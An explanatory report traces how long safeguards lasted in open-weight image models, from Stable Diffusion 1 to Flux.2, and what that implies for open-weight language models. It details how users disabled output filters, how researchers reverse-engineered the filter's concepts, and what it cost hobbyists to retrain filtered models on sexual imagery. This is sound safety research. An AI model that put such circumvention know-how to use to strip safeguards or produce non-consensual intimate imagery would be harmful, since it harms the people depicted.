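# How long safeguards lasted in open-weight image models, and what that predicts for open-weight language models

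## How open-weight image models work and what safeguards they carried

An open-weight image model is an image generator whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. A user types a description, called a prompt, and the model produces a matching picture. The best-known family is Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI and a group of academic researchers released in August 2022. Other people soon began to modify the model and share the results. By the time version 2 appeared three months later, people had built hundreds of other models from the first version, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*.

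Developers shipped these models with safeguards against uses such as non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. The safeguards ranged from a paragraph in the licence to limits on what the model could draw. Users undid many of them in public, on websites that show upload dates and download counts, so researchers can check roughly how long each kind lasted and what it took to remove. Developers of open-weight language models, which produce text, face the same problem, and the record of image models is one of the few sources of evidence for predicting how long their safeguards will last.

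### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). It has three parts: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers; a denoising network, usually a U-Net, which produces most of the image content; and an autoencoder, which compresses images and expands them again.

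The denoising network learns by cleaning up noise. In training, the developer's software takes a captioned image, compresses it, adds a random amount of noise and has the network predict the noise. The training objective is to make this error small on average:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Here ε is the noise that the software added, z_t is the noisy compressed image at noise level t, τ(y) is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of ε. The objective doesn't measure whether a picture is acceptable, so the network learns to draw whatever the training images and captions contain.

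To make a new picture, the program runs this in reverse:

1. The text encoder converts the prompt into vectors (ordered lists of numbers).
2. The program fills a small grid with pure random noise. The denoising network estimates the noise in the grid, the program removes some of it, and the two repeat this many times. At each pass the network consults the prompt through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets every region of the grid weigh each word differently.
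3. The decoder, which is the second half of the autoencoder, turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

The small grid is the "latent" in the name, and it is why the technology reached home computers. According to the Stable Diffusion 2.1 model card hosted by Microsoft, the grid is 8 times smaller than the image along each side, and each cell holds four numbers. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers, and its latent grid has 16,384, or 48 times fewer. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the version released to the public in August 2022 needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, little enough to run on a gaming PC.

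### What a download lets a user do

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) contrasts this with open models, whose weights users can run and modify on their own machines without the developer's oversight. Users also control all the software around the weights and can pass copies to others.

The developer also cannot take the file back. The first release was licensed under *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the original model. The licence reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The licensor has no practical way to enforce either clause on a copy stored on a private disk.

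Users change models in four main ways, and the differences between them matter for what a safeguard has to withstand.

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model (the base model) on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and shifts the model's output in general, for example toward anime or medical scans. It produces a new file as large as the original.

Personalisation is fine-tuning that teaches a model one particular subject. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, showed that three to five photographs are enough. Their method links the subject to a rare string of characters, so that a prompt combining the string with an ordinary noun such as "dog" produces that specific dog in new settings. Training on so few pictures tends to weaken the model's ability to generate other dogs, so the method also trains on pictures of ordinary dogs that the model generated beforehand.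 The process took about five minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Ruiz and colleagues tested it on 30 objects and pets, but it also works on people, which is why it matters to the history of non-consensual intimate imagery. DreamBooth usually retrains the entire model, which takes a lot of computing and storage, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

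LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, removed most of that bulk. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. Much of a neural network consists of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning changes every entry in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number that the trainer chooses. For example, a 1280 by 1280 matrix holds 1,638,400 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each hold 1280 × 16 = 20,480 numbers, so the trainer adjusts only 40,960, or 2.5% as many. The method relies on the change that a new task requires being simple, even when the matrix itself is not. Hu and colleagues found that this held for the language model GPT-3, where a rank of one or two could be enough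 for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. A saved adaptation of that model shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A user of the code-sharing site GitHub was the first to try LoRA on Stable Diffusion, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, and Hugging Face then built it into Diffusers, its widely used library for running such models. LoRA still takes little time and memory, even though models have grown. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) describes training a much larger model, from Black Forest Labs, to imitate a painter's style. The run trained about 4.7 million of the model's 11.9 billion parameters, and took 41 minutes and about 9 gigabytes of memory on one consumer graphics card. Memory use was that low because the frozen base model was also compressed; ordinary LoRA used 26 gigabytes, and full fine-tuning would need an estimated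 120.

Merging needs no training, and the term has two meanings. A user can add BA into W permanently, which produces an ordinary-looking full model that includes the change. A user can also blend two complete models by taking a weighted average of their matching weights, which gives the result some of the abilities of each. Users can also load several LoRAs onto one base model at once. One person can therefore train an add-on that thousands of others download and combine without doing any training themselves.

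### Five safeguards and where they sit

A user who holds the weights has different things to overcome depending on where a developer or website put the protection.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What undoing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Outside the model, in a legal text | No technical work |
| Output filter | Outside the weights, in the accompanying software | Control of the software, which a local user has |
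| Data filtering | In the weights, as something the model never learned | Suitable images and further training |
| Concept erasure | In the weights, as an edit after training | Further training, or prompts that the edit did not cover |
| Hub moderation | In distribution | Another source for the file |

The 2022 licence has eleven use restrictions, including bans on using the model to break the law, exploit minors, harass people or offer medical advice. No clause specifically addresses sexual images, although those on harassment and unlawful use would cover many that depict real people. Anyone who distributes a variant must pass on the same restrictions. Stability AI's launch announcement described the licence as focused on "the ethical and legal use of the model as your responsibility", and the licence could do little more than assign users that responsibility. A legal critique, *Open RAIL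 M Unclear* (2023), points out that distributors must make the restrictions enforceable but have no duty to enforce them, and that the wording leaves unclear who could.

The **output filter** is a separate program that checks the finished picture. The version in Diffusers, described in Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (2022), converts the picture into a vector and compares it with 17 stored vectors, each standing for a sensitive concept. If the picture's vector is too close to any of them, the user gets a black image. Hugging Face contributor natolambert explained in *Add safety module functionality to readme* that the concepts were hidden to hinder reverse-engineering, but researchers recovered them anyway, in a paper that Boykis discusses. The filter also wrongly blocked a picture of dolphins that Boykis had requested.

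Accounts differ on how widely the filter applied. Stability AI said at launch that the software package included it by default, with settings that users could easily adjust. Boykis wrote that the copy people downloaded to run themselves had no filter. Either way, it restricted only those who chose to keep it. This kind of filter is much harder to avoid on a company's own servers. According to Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, the company now filters prompts and outputs on its hosted services, while its open models have a licence and filtered training data.

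In **data filtering**, the developer removes unwanted material before training so that the model never learns to draw it. For version 2 of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI used a detector from LAION, the non-profit that compiled the training images. The detector scores each image by how likely it is to be unsafe, and Stability AI set a strict cut-off of 0.1.

Deciding what to remove is hard because image models can combine concepts that they saw only separately. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes the concept a developer wants to prevent from the concepts filtered out. To block a combination, the developer has to filter out at least one of its component concepts, and the model then loses that concept for harmless uses too. Someone who wants the content back needs images and a training run,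 rather than just switching something off, though the methods above have made both fairly cheap.

With **concept erasure**, the developer trains the model on the full dataset, then edits the weights so that prompts for a chosen concept produce something else. This aims for a similar result to retraining on a cleaned dataset but takes far less compute. The risk is that the edit breaks the link between a word and an image but leaves the model able to draw the image. Erasure has mostly been a subject of academic research, and Stability AI does not list it among its safeguards, so the evidence on it comes mainly from laboratories.

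**Hub moderation.** Model-sharing hubs are websites where users upload and download models. Hawkins and colleagues found that, at the end of 2024, Hugging Face's rules barred content that depicted people without their explicit consent. The site appeared to act mostly on complaints. Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models, barred suggestive pictures of real people, but its policy covered pictures on the site and did not clearly extend to models that could make them. Such moderation can make a variant harder to find, but it has no effect on copies that people already have.

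The dominant method of safety training for language models is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Image models had little that was comparable. Stable Diffusion's denoising network cannot decline, because it turns any grid of noise into some picture, and a separate program produces the black square. Of the five safeguards, concept erasure is probably the most similar to refusal training, since both alter a model that has already learned the unwanted material. Data filtering applies more directly to language models, because developers can filter text as well as images. What happened to a licence or a detachable filter is much weaker evidence of what happens to a model trained to refuse.

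### What durability means

Durability is how much it takes to undo a safeguard, counted in time, data, money, skill and people. Creţu and colleagues offer a formula for the first of these. A safeguard holds against a given attacker if

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q_\alpha \geq t_{\max}$$

where t₁ is the time to modify the model, t₂ the time to make and check one image, and Q_α the number of attempts that give the attacker a probability α of at least one success. The developer picks t_max, for example 20 years. If one attempt in five succeeds, 14 attempts give better than a 95% chance, so a filter that only lowers the success rate buys little when an image takes seconds. For open-weight models, Creţu and colleagues argue, the term to raise is t₁, ideally until modifying the model costs about as much as training a new one. Current methods take less than an hour on hardware that is cheap to rent.

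The formula leaves out the skill an attacker needs, which can fall while the model stays the same. Modifying an image model once meant adapting research code. Creţu and colleagues note that there are now tutorials that demand little technical knowledge, and that some web services offer one-click personalisation. The formula also assumes that each attacker works alone. If one skilled person spends a month and thousands of dollars restoring a model's ability to generate some content and then uploads the result, everyone else only has to download it. Any figure for durability therefore needs to specify whether it applies to the first person to get around the safeguard or to those who come later.

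### An imperfect natural experiment

The first two versions of Stable Diffusion provide something close to a natural experiment, a comparison of cases with an important difference that no researcher assigned, on how much data filtering matters outside the laboratory. Version 1 was trained on data that included sexual images, version 2 on data strictly filtered to remove them, and people were free to use either. A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but nobody trained two versions that differed only in the filtering and gave them to random groups of users.

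The versions also differed in other ways, which makes them harder to compare. Their denoising networks were nearly the same size: *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the paper on a later and larger release, lists 860 million parameters for version 1.5 and 865 million for version 2.1. But version 2 had a new text encoder, so prompts that people had refined on version 1 no longer worked as well. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2.0 also made it harder to get pictures of celebrities and lost much of version 1's ability to imitate living artists. Licence terms changed between releases as well.

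According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter in 2.0 "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made good pictures of people harder to get. The company loosened the filter within weeks. The filter could have driven users away from 2.0 by making portraits worse or by removing sexual content, and download counts don't separate these two reasons.

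Version 1 also had a head start in add-ons. The vectors that carry the prompt into the denoising network have 768 numbers in version 1, 1,024 in version 2 and 2,048 in SDXL. A LoRA that alters the matrices applied to those vectors does not fit another generation, so anyone who moved to a new generation left a growing collection of add-ons behind. Version 2 offered little in return. In a test by Podell and colleagues, people picking their favourite image from four model set-ups chose version 1.5 in 7.9% of cases, version 2.1 in 6.7%, and one of two SDXL set-ups in the rest.

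Most of these differences gave people reasons to stay with version 1 rather than move to version 2, even if they had no interest in sexual images. Version 2's low use would therefore make the filter's effect look larger than it was. SDXL also started without the old add-ons, but its better pictures gave users a reason to switch.

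## The release record from Stable Diffusion 1 to the models of 2026

People had been able to download an unfiltered model for 94 days before Stability AI first released one trained on filtered data. The release dates therefore matter as much as the safeguards.

| Release | Date | Released by | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 22 August 2022 | CompVis and Stability AI | Licence, output filter |
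| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20 October 2022 | Runway | Licence, output filter |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 24 November 2022 | Stability AI | Licence, data filter with a cut-off of 0.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7 December 2022 | Stability AI | Licence, data filter loosened to 0.98 |
| SDXL 1.0 | 26 July 2023 | Stability AI | Licence, data filter |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 12 June 2024 | Stability AI | Licence, data filter, adversarial testing |

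### The output filter of version 1

Stability AI released the model to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public 12 days later. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) traces the output filter to a code change three days before the public release. The weights may have leaked before then. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, someone reportedly posted the model on an anonymous message board, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The database dates the incident to 17 August, about two days before the code change. Two days after the public release, Reddit banned three forums for sexual images made with the model.

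Stability AI described the filter in its launch post as a tool to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user", presenting it as a convenience for the user rather than a barrier to misuse.

The test itself is simple. Let v be the vector for the finished picture, c_i the stored vector for one of the 17 concepts, and t_i the threshold for that concept. The software blacks out the picture if, for at least one concept,

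$$\frac{v \cdot c_i}{\|v\|\,\|c_i\|} > t_i - \delta$$

The left side is the cosine similarity, which approaches 1 as the directions of two vectors converge. The software first compares the picture with three "special care" vectors. If one matches, it sets δ to 0.01, which makes all 17 thresholds slightly stricter; otherwise δ is zero. Rando and colleagues worked out that the three vectors represent depictions of children.

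They also recovered 15 of the 17 main concepts exactly and the other two nearly so. All 17 were sexual. The filter let violence and gore through, and it put no limit on realistic pictures of real people in nonsexual contexts. It was unreliable even for nudity, and one reworded prompt got explicit images past it about half the time. It also blocked harmless pictures, including eight of 15 attempts to generate Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, though it blocked none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of suppressing inappropriate images, used other detectors for its measurements because the built-in filter raised so many false alarms. These false alarms gave even people with no interest in sexual images a reason to turn the filter off.

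Turning off the filter took no special skill. In a September 2022 letter archived by Vote Smart, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress from California, complained to two White House advisers that users could easily circumvent it through the open-source code. Nobody recorded when a user first disabled the filter, but the date would mean little because Stability AI had announced that the settings were adjustable.

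*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the licence, the beta testing and the filter together did not substantially hinder misuse. It contrasts the release with DALL-E 2, a closed image model that OpenAI launched in April 2022. OpenAI reported that it filtered the training data, screened prompts and pictures on its own servers, and suspended suspicious accounts. Users could not remove any of these protections. Researchers still got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Because OpenAI used so many protections at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the output filter contributed.

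### The dispute over version 1.5

Runway, which makes AI tools for video and images, published version 1.5 on 20 October 2022, according to the page's edit history at Hugging Face (2022). That was 59 days after the first public release. The licence was the same, and the download still included the output filter.

Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread attached to the model, Hugging Face employee julien-c reported that the company had called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied there that the model continued research Runway and the Munich group had already published, that there had been no breach, and that Stability AI had donated the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

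Runway had a fair claim to the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* had credited Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of the Munich group with leading the project, and the licence on the earlier versions allowed anyone to distribute modified ones. Stability AI's reason for not releasing 1.5 itself is less clear. Several commenters blamed Eshoo's letter and supposed that the company first wanted to make sexual images harder to produce. According to julien-c, the takedown request was only about ownership.

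In a 2024 policy submission, Stability AI attributes version 1.5 to Runway and counts itself as the exclusive developer only from 2.0 onward. A spokesperson told reporters the same thing, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, but the article also reports that Stability AI paid for the computing power used to train the model. Whatever the company's reason for waiting, the episode shows a weakness that doesn't depend on what users do. When several organisations hold the weights and the right to publish them, none can delay a release to add a safeguard unless the others agree.

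### Version 2.0 and the reason for filtering

In October, Rando and colleagues argued that cleaning a model's training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter. Stability AI took this approach with version 2.0, which came out on 24 November, 35 days after Runway's release. It trained the model from scratch on images that LAION's detector had scored as safe.

Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained the decision on Discord, a chat service where many users gathered. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes his message that you "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model". NSFW, "not safe for work", refers here to sexual images. Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model that had learned both could generate sexual images of children. One of the two had to be left out, and Mostaque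 chose the sexual images.

He did not expect the omission to be permanent. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports his view that removing content from a trained model is hard and adding it is much easier. He compared the model to a pizza base that users top themselves, and reminded critics that they could fine-tune it on sexual images. That conflicts with his reason for filtering. Version 2.0 could still draw children, so anyone who fine-tuned it on adult pornography would have a model that could draw both children and sexual images, the combination he wanted to prevent. The filter could keep that combination out of the file Stability AI published, but it gave much weaker protection against what other people built from it.

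The company also stopped relying on two layers of protection. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, a user who ran a picture bot on Twitter found that Hugging Face's software loaded version 2.0 without the output filter by default. The user reported that producing sexual images was "trivial" and attached the filter from version 1.5 to keep them out of the bot's output. The test was informal, and the user gave no count of attempts or definition of what was sexual. It does suggest that the filtering was incomplete within days of the release, before anyone had retrained the model.

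Users immediately complained that Stability AI had "nerfed" (weakened) the model, and one called the removal of sexual images censorship and contrary to the spirit of open source. A group that made sexual images planned a crowdfunding campaign for a model without restrictions. Users also complained that adding the name of the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski to prompts, which they had routinely done to get polished pictures, no longer had any visible effect. Others liked that the new version followed prompts better and could match the depth of an existing picture.

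### What the two thresholds mean

LAION's detector scores each image from 0 to 1, and the developer discards every image that scores above the cut-off. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls the 0.1 cut-off for 2.0 "conservative".

In an invented example, a picture of a mountain scores 0.01, one of a swimmer scores 0.3 and a pornographic photograph scores 0.99. A cut-off of 0.1 keeps only the mountain in the training data. A cut-off of 0.98, which Stability AI adopted for version 2.1, keeps the swimmer too and removes only the pornographic photograph.

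How much difference this made depends on how the scores are spread. If the detector scored nearly every image close to 0 or close to 1, both cut-offs would select almost the same data. Stability AI acknowledged that the strict filter had removed a great many images of people, which suggests that middling scores were common, at least for pictures with people in them. The looser filter also keeps images that are very likely unsafe by the detector's own scoring, such as one scored at 0.9. Stability AI said that the new filter "still stripped out adult content", but with a cut-off of 0.98 that can be true only of images scored as almost certainly unsafe.

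Version 2.1 came out 13 days after 2.0, and Stability AI made it by training 2.0 further. Its *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card* reports that the higher-resolution version received 55,000 more steps on the strictly filtered data, then 155,000 with the cut-off at 0.98. (A step is one update of the weights, based on one batch of images.) The card still gives 0.1 in its general description of the training data, probably because that paragraph was copied from the card for 2.0. According to Hugging Face, the lower-resolution version received 220,000 steps at 0.98. It had already had 1.4 million steps under the strict filter, so the looser data accounted for about 14% of its training steps.

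The company said, "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters." It described the change as a way to reduce false positives, harmless pictures that the filter had wrongly removed. It did not say it had changed its mind about sexual images.

### Whether the filter or the text encoder made the pictures worse

Many users thought that censorship had ruined version 2.0, but the main rival explanation is its new text encoder. Stability AI had replaced CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on undisclosed data, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on a public dataset. Mostaque said that CLIP's data had been full of artists and celebrities and that LAION's was not. If a painter's name rarely appears in an encoder's training data, the encoder turns the name into a vector that carries little information about the painter's style. The denoising network then has too little information to reproduce that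 style from the name, even if the paintings were in its own training data.

The encoder better explains the lost artist styles. "There has been no specific filtering of artists here," Mostaque told The Verge. He had an interest in saying so, and he did not answer when the reporter asked whether the company was trying to avoid lawsuits. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, thought it reasonable to assume that it was. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* claims, without citing evidence, that Stability AI deleted famous artists' names from the image labels, which contradicts Mostaque. In both accounts, the paintings stayed in the data, and the filter for sexual images did not make Rutkowski's name stop working.

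Some of the apparent loss was due to unfamiliarity with the model. Willison (2022), a software developer, notes in *29th November 2022*, a blog entry from five days after the release, that negative prompts, which list what the picture should not contain, worked extremely well. This improvement required no retraining.

For pictures of people, however, the evidence points to the filter. Version 2.1 kept the text encoder of 2.0 but changed the filter, and Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking AI training, also blamed the poor results on an overly aggressive filter, together with a wider focus on subjects other than people. Stability AI's admission carries some weight, since a developer has little reason to invent a fault in its own filter. But version 2.1 also had more training, which might have improved the hands under any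 filter. Stability AI said that 2.1 handled many old prompts and art styles better too. Since the encoder had not changed, it can't have been the only reason 2.0 did worse on them.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 probably lost quality because its filter also threw out swimmers, portraits and crowds, rather than because the model never saw pornography. In 2.1, Stability AI kept a filter for sexual images but let in the pictures that the detector had been unsure about, and the model produced acceptable images of people again. A more accurate detector might have allowed a strict filter without the damage. But loosening the filter late in training didn't make users prefer 2.1 to 1.5, which still did slightly better in the preference test by Podell and colleagues.

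### SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3

Stability AI kept filtering after this. It says on its safety page that it filters the training data of every version of Stable Diffusion it developed alone, including SDXL. The page gives no cut-off for the filter, so nobody can tell where SDXL falls between the settings of 2.0 and 2.1. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a review by a group that rates media for families, noted that the July 2023 update was meant to block some of the most objectionable content, but that the open release let anyone remove the protections in new applications.

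SDXL was received much better than 2.0, which counts against the idea that any filter for sexual images will ruin a model's pictures of people. But SDXL was also about three times larger and had a new design, so it may have lost some quality to filtering and still produced good pictures.

The argument resumed when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a model with two billion parameters, on 12 June 2024. Within hours, users were posting generated pictures of people with fused or missing limbs, and a woman lying on grass became the standard example. Many users blamed the removal of nude images from the training data. On 5 July, Stability AI conceded that the model had not met the community's expectations and relaxed its licence, without changing the weights. It released a replacement, version 3.5, on 22 October.

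Filtering may have caused the broken bodies in version 3, and the experience of 2.0 makes that plausible. But the cause could also be the model's modest size, faults in its training, or safety training that Stability AI may have applied afterwards. SDXL had filtered data too, and it did not become notorious for the same fault. A conclusive test would be to train the same model with and without the filter, and only Stability AI had the data to do that. The evidence against filtering is therefore weaker for version 3 than for 2.0, where the developer itself named the filter as the cause.

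Stability AI tested version 3 more thoroughly than its predecessors, as far as its own reports show. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, the company says it filtered the training data, then tried to provoke harmful output before release. A British police unit that investigates online child abuse took part in the tests of version 3 and could not get the model to produce abuse images. In routine tests, the company uses prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity in place of prompts for abuse images. It reports that it tested all its models this way and found problems in none.

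The report also mentions "safety LoRAs" and fine-tuning to remove harmful concepts before release. This is close to concept erasure, although Stability AI doesn't use the term, so such methods are now in use outside the laboratory. The published summary doesn't explain whether the company merges the LoRAs into the weights. If it ships them as separate files, they have no effect unless users load them. The summary also doesn't mention any test in which someone fine-tuned a model before trying to misuse it. A police unit failed to get abuse images from the original file, which is good evidence about that file but little evidence about the variants that users make from it.

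Stability AI has since tightened its terms. Civitai told users in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that the company would prohibit sexually explicit output from its models from 31 July 2025. Stability AI's first licence, issued nearly three years earlier, had no specific clause on the subject. Civitai, which had a business to protect, withdrew Stability AI's core models from its own image-generation service in response, but Stability AI could not control private copies.

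In 2024 Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* also made Mostaque's argument a formal commitment to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in the company's training data.

### Flux and the other open models of 2025 and 2026

By then several of Stable Diffusion's inventors had left Stability AI. Rombach, Blattmann and Esser founded Black Forest Labs, which released Flux.1 on 1 August 2024, seven weeks after Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Flux.1 rendered people well, and many users disappointed by Stability AI's model switched to it.

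Black Forest Labs has described its safeguards most fully for its later models. Its model card for Flux.1 Kontext, an image editor whose weights it published in June 2025, describes filtering sexual images out of the training data, working with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images, then fine-tuning the model in several rounds to suppress its ability to make abuse images or non-consensual intimate imagery. The licence legally requires people who run the model to use an output filter, as Stable Diffusion did in 2022, or review the pictures by hand.

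The company says it followed a similar process for Flux.2, released in November 2025. By its account, outside testers tried to get the model to produce such images from text alone and from uploaded photographs, and the company then trained it further based on what they found. Tests like these measure how a model responds to prompts and pictures, but not how well the suppression holds up under fine-tuning. Smaller versions, called Flux.2 Klein, followed in January 2026.

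Reporting by the developers of competing models is uneven. Alibaba released Qwen-Image in August 2025, and its technical report lists a filter for sexual and violent images among the steps for cleaning the training data. Willison (2025) had to verify an account by text message to try the model in an online demonstration, a check that does not apply to people who run the weights themselves.

The pattern of 2022 has partly repeated in video. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a few open-weight video models have become the main tools for realistic sexual deepfakes, and they blame developers who release such models without effective data filtering or later safeguards. One company's filter can't prevent these deepfakes, because users can switch to another developer's model.

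### How each safeguard ended

Only some of these safeguards ended because users defeated them. The clearest case is version 1's output filter, which users removed by changing a setting or a few lines of code. The filter lasted almost no time after release, and it was never in place for anyone who had the leaked weights.

Stability AI itself withdrew the strict data filter of 2.0 after 13 days, under pressure from users whose complaints were largely about something other than sexual images. When a safeguard makes a product worse for ordinary customers, the developer has a commercial reason to weaken it, even if an attacker would find it hard to undo. Version 2.1 kept a data filter, though a less strict one, and Stability AI later added protections again.

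Many other users kept the model they had. A month before 2.0 appeared, one commenter in the dispute over version 1.5 had predicted that restrictions on future versions would only mean that fewer people upgraded. On the day of the release, another user told anyone upset about the loss of celebrity nudes not to worry, because "you already can". A case study published two years later (Partnership on AI, 2024) reports that variants of version 1.5 further trained on adult sexual images were still the most popular way to make child abuse imagery in the offender communities it describes.

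People who stayed with version 1.5 avoided the data filter in 2.0. Their choice shows that filtering a new model does little to prevent misuse while a capable unfiltered one is available, but it doesn't show how hard the filter would have been to undo. The evidence on that comes from people who tried to train the missing content back into the filtered models.

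## What it cost communities to put filtered content back

Retraining a filtered model on sexual images has cost from a few thousand dollars to roughly $300,000, according to the few makers who have published figures. The best-documented projects started from SDXL and Flux.1. Most of the makers wanted much more than the missing content, such as better anime or closer adherence to prompts, so their spending probably overstates the cost of undoing a filter alone. But the figures also come from projects that succeeded, since makers who gave up had no model to announce and little reason to publish their expenses.

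### The price of adding one person

The documented change to a model's weights that takes the fewest resources is training it to generate one person's face. Hawkins and colleagues report that making a LoRA of one person can take as few as 20 photographs, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. They collected these figures from model descriptions and online tutorials rather than training models themselves, and the time and memory figures come from a video promoting the method. Some of the most popular models used about 200 photographs.

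More recent figures for ordinary uses are similar. *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes* (Batifol, 2026) describes a run on a small Flux.2 model that takes about an hour on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, or costs about $0.50 on a rented one. Batifol works for Black Forest Labs, which has an interest in making its model look easy to customise, but *FLUX.2 Klein LoRA fine-tuning and image generation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a time of 15 to 45 minutes for the same kind of training. Fifteen minutes is therefore fast but believable. At Batifol's price, five attempts would cost $2.50.

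People without the hardware or patience to put filtered content back themselves can pay someone else to do it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models whose makers advertise them for uses that model hubs prohibit or restrict. One commercial campaign behind 668 such models also built models to order and had completed 914 commissions.

A LoRA of a face supplies only a likeness, though, and does not undo a data filter. A user who wants intimate imagery also needs a base model that can draw naked bodies. Version 1.5 could do that at release. With a filtered model, somebody had to restore the ability first, and the documented efforts to do so used millions of images.

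### One hobbyist's six days of training

The most complete account is *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL for 40M samples*, in which a hobbyist describes retraining SDXL to make photorealistic pictures, both sexual and ordinary. The hobbyist published it because there is little information on how people train the large SDXL variants.

The dataset had 6,716,761 images. The maker rented a machine with eight H100s, the data-centre processors that succeeded the A100, and trained on 40 million samples. (A sample is one image shown to the model once, so the model saw each picture about six times.) The machine processed 80 images a second and finished in just under six days. That is enough to work out the computing in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour:

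$$\frac{40{,}000{,}000 \text{ samples}}{80 \text{ per second}} = 500{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 139 \text{ hours}$$

$$139 \text{ hours} \times 8 \text{ processors} \approx 1{,}110 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The maker's usual supplier charged about $3 per H100-hour, according to the sequel, *The Gory Details of Finetuning SDXL and Wasting $16k*. At that price, the run would cost $3,330. The maker reports about $3,600, and the difference could come from time spent setting up the machine and copying files.

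Training one of the early Stable Diffusion models from scratch reportedly took about 150,000 GPU-hours. The hobbyist's run used 0.7% as many, but on H100s, which are faster than the processors Stability AI used in 2022. If one H100 did the work of three of those processors, the share would rise to about 2%. SDXL is larger than its predecessors and presumably took more computing to train, which would lower the share.

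The run was so cheap because the filter had removed one subject and left nearly everything else. SDXL could already render light on skin, draw rooms in perspective, and match images to text. The hobbyist paid only to add the missing subject, whereas Stability AI had to pay to train all those other abilities. Data filtering has this weakness in any model that is otherwise good, because the better the model is at everything else, the less training it needs to learn the filtered subject.

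The $3,600 covers only the final training run. The maker also rated 2,000 images by hand to train a program that judged picture quality, corrected hundreds of captions to train other programs that cleaned up the rest, and ran these programs over all 6.7 million images. Counting the maker's hours at a professional wage would make the total much larger. The maker had also learned what to fix from a previous version, which was trained on 30 million samples.

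One problem to fix in the second version was that the first "had no idea how to draw an ice cream cone". The maker attributes this to the narrow range of things that appear in sexual pictures. SDXL could presumably draw an ice cream cone before, so the first retraining seems to have overwritten some of what the base model knew. For the second version the maker added two million ordinary images, and reports that the sexual pictures improved as well, with better lighting and more interesting backgrounds. Much of the work, and nearly a third of the images, went into preserving the model's other abilities while restoring the sexual content.

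### How a $10,000 run became a $16,000 one

The same hobbyist then tried a larger run, with 13 million images and 150 million samples. They planned to train it in the background with little effort, for about $10,000. A new supplier was advertising H100s at $1 an hour, which would have cut the cost to $3,300, but its machines could not store the whole dataset. The hobbyist spent two months writing software to get around this, then gave up and rented 32 H100s elsewhere.

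On the new machines, the model's error rose sharply and ruined the run three times in a row. The maker changed the settings, and the fourth attempt finished in about six days. The failures added about $6,000 to the cost. The maker reported that the resulting model was better at photographs, but it was poor at anime, which the maker had hoped it would also do well.

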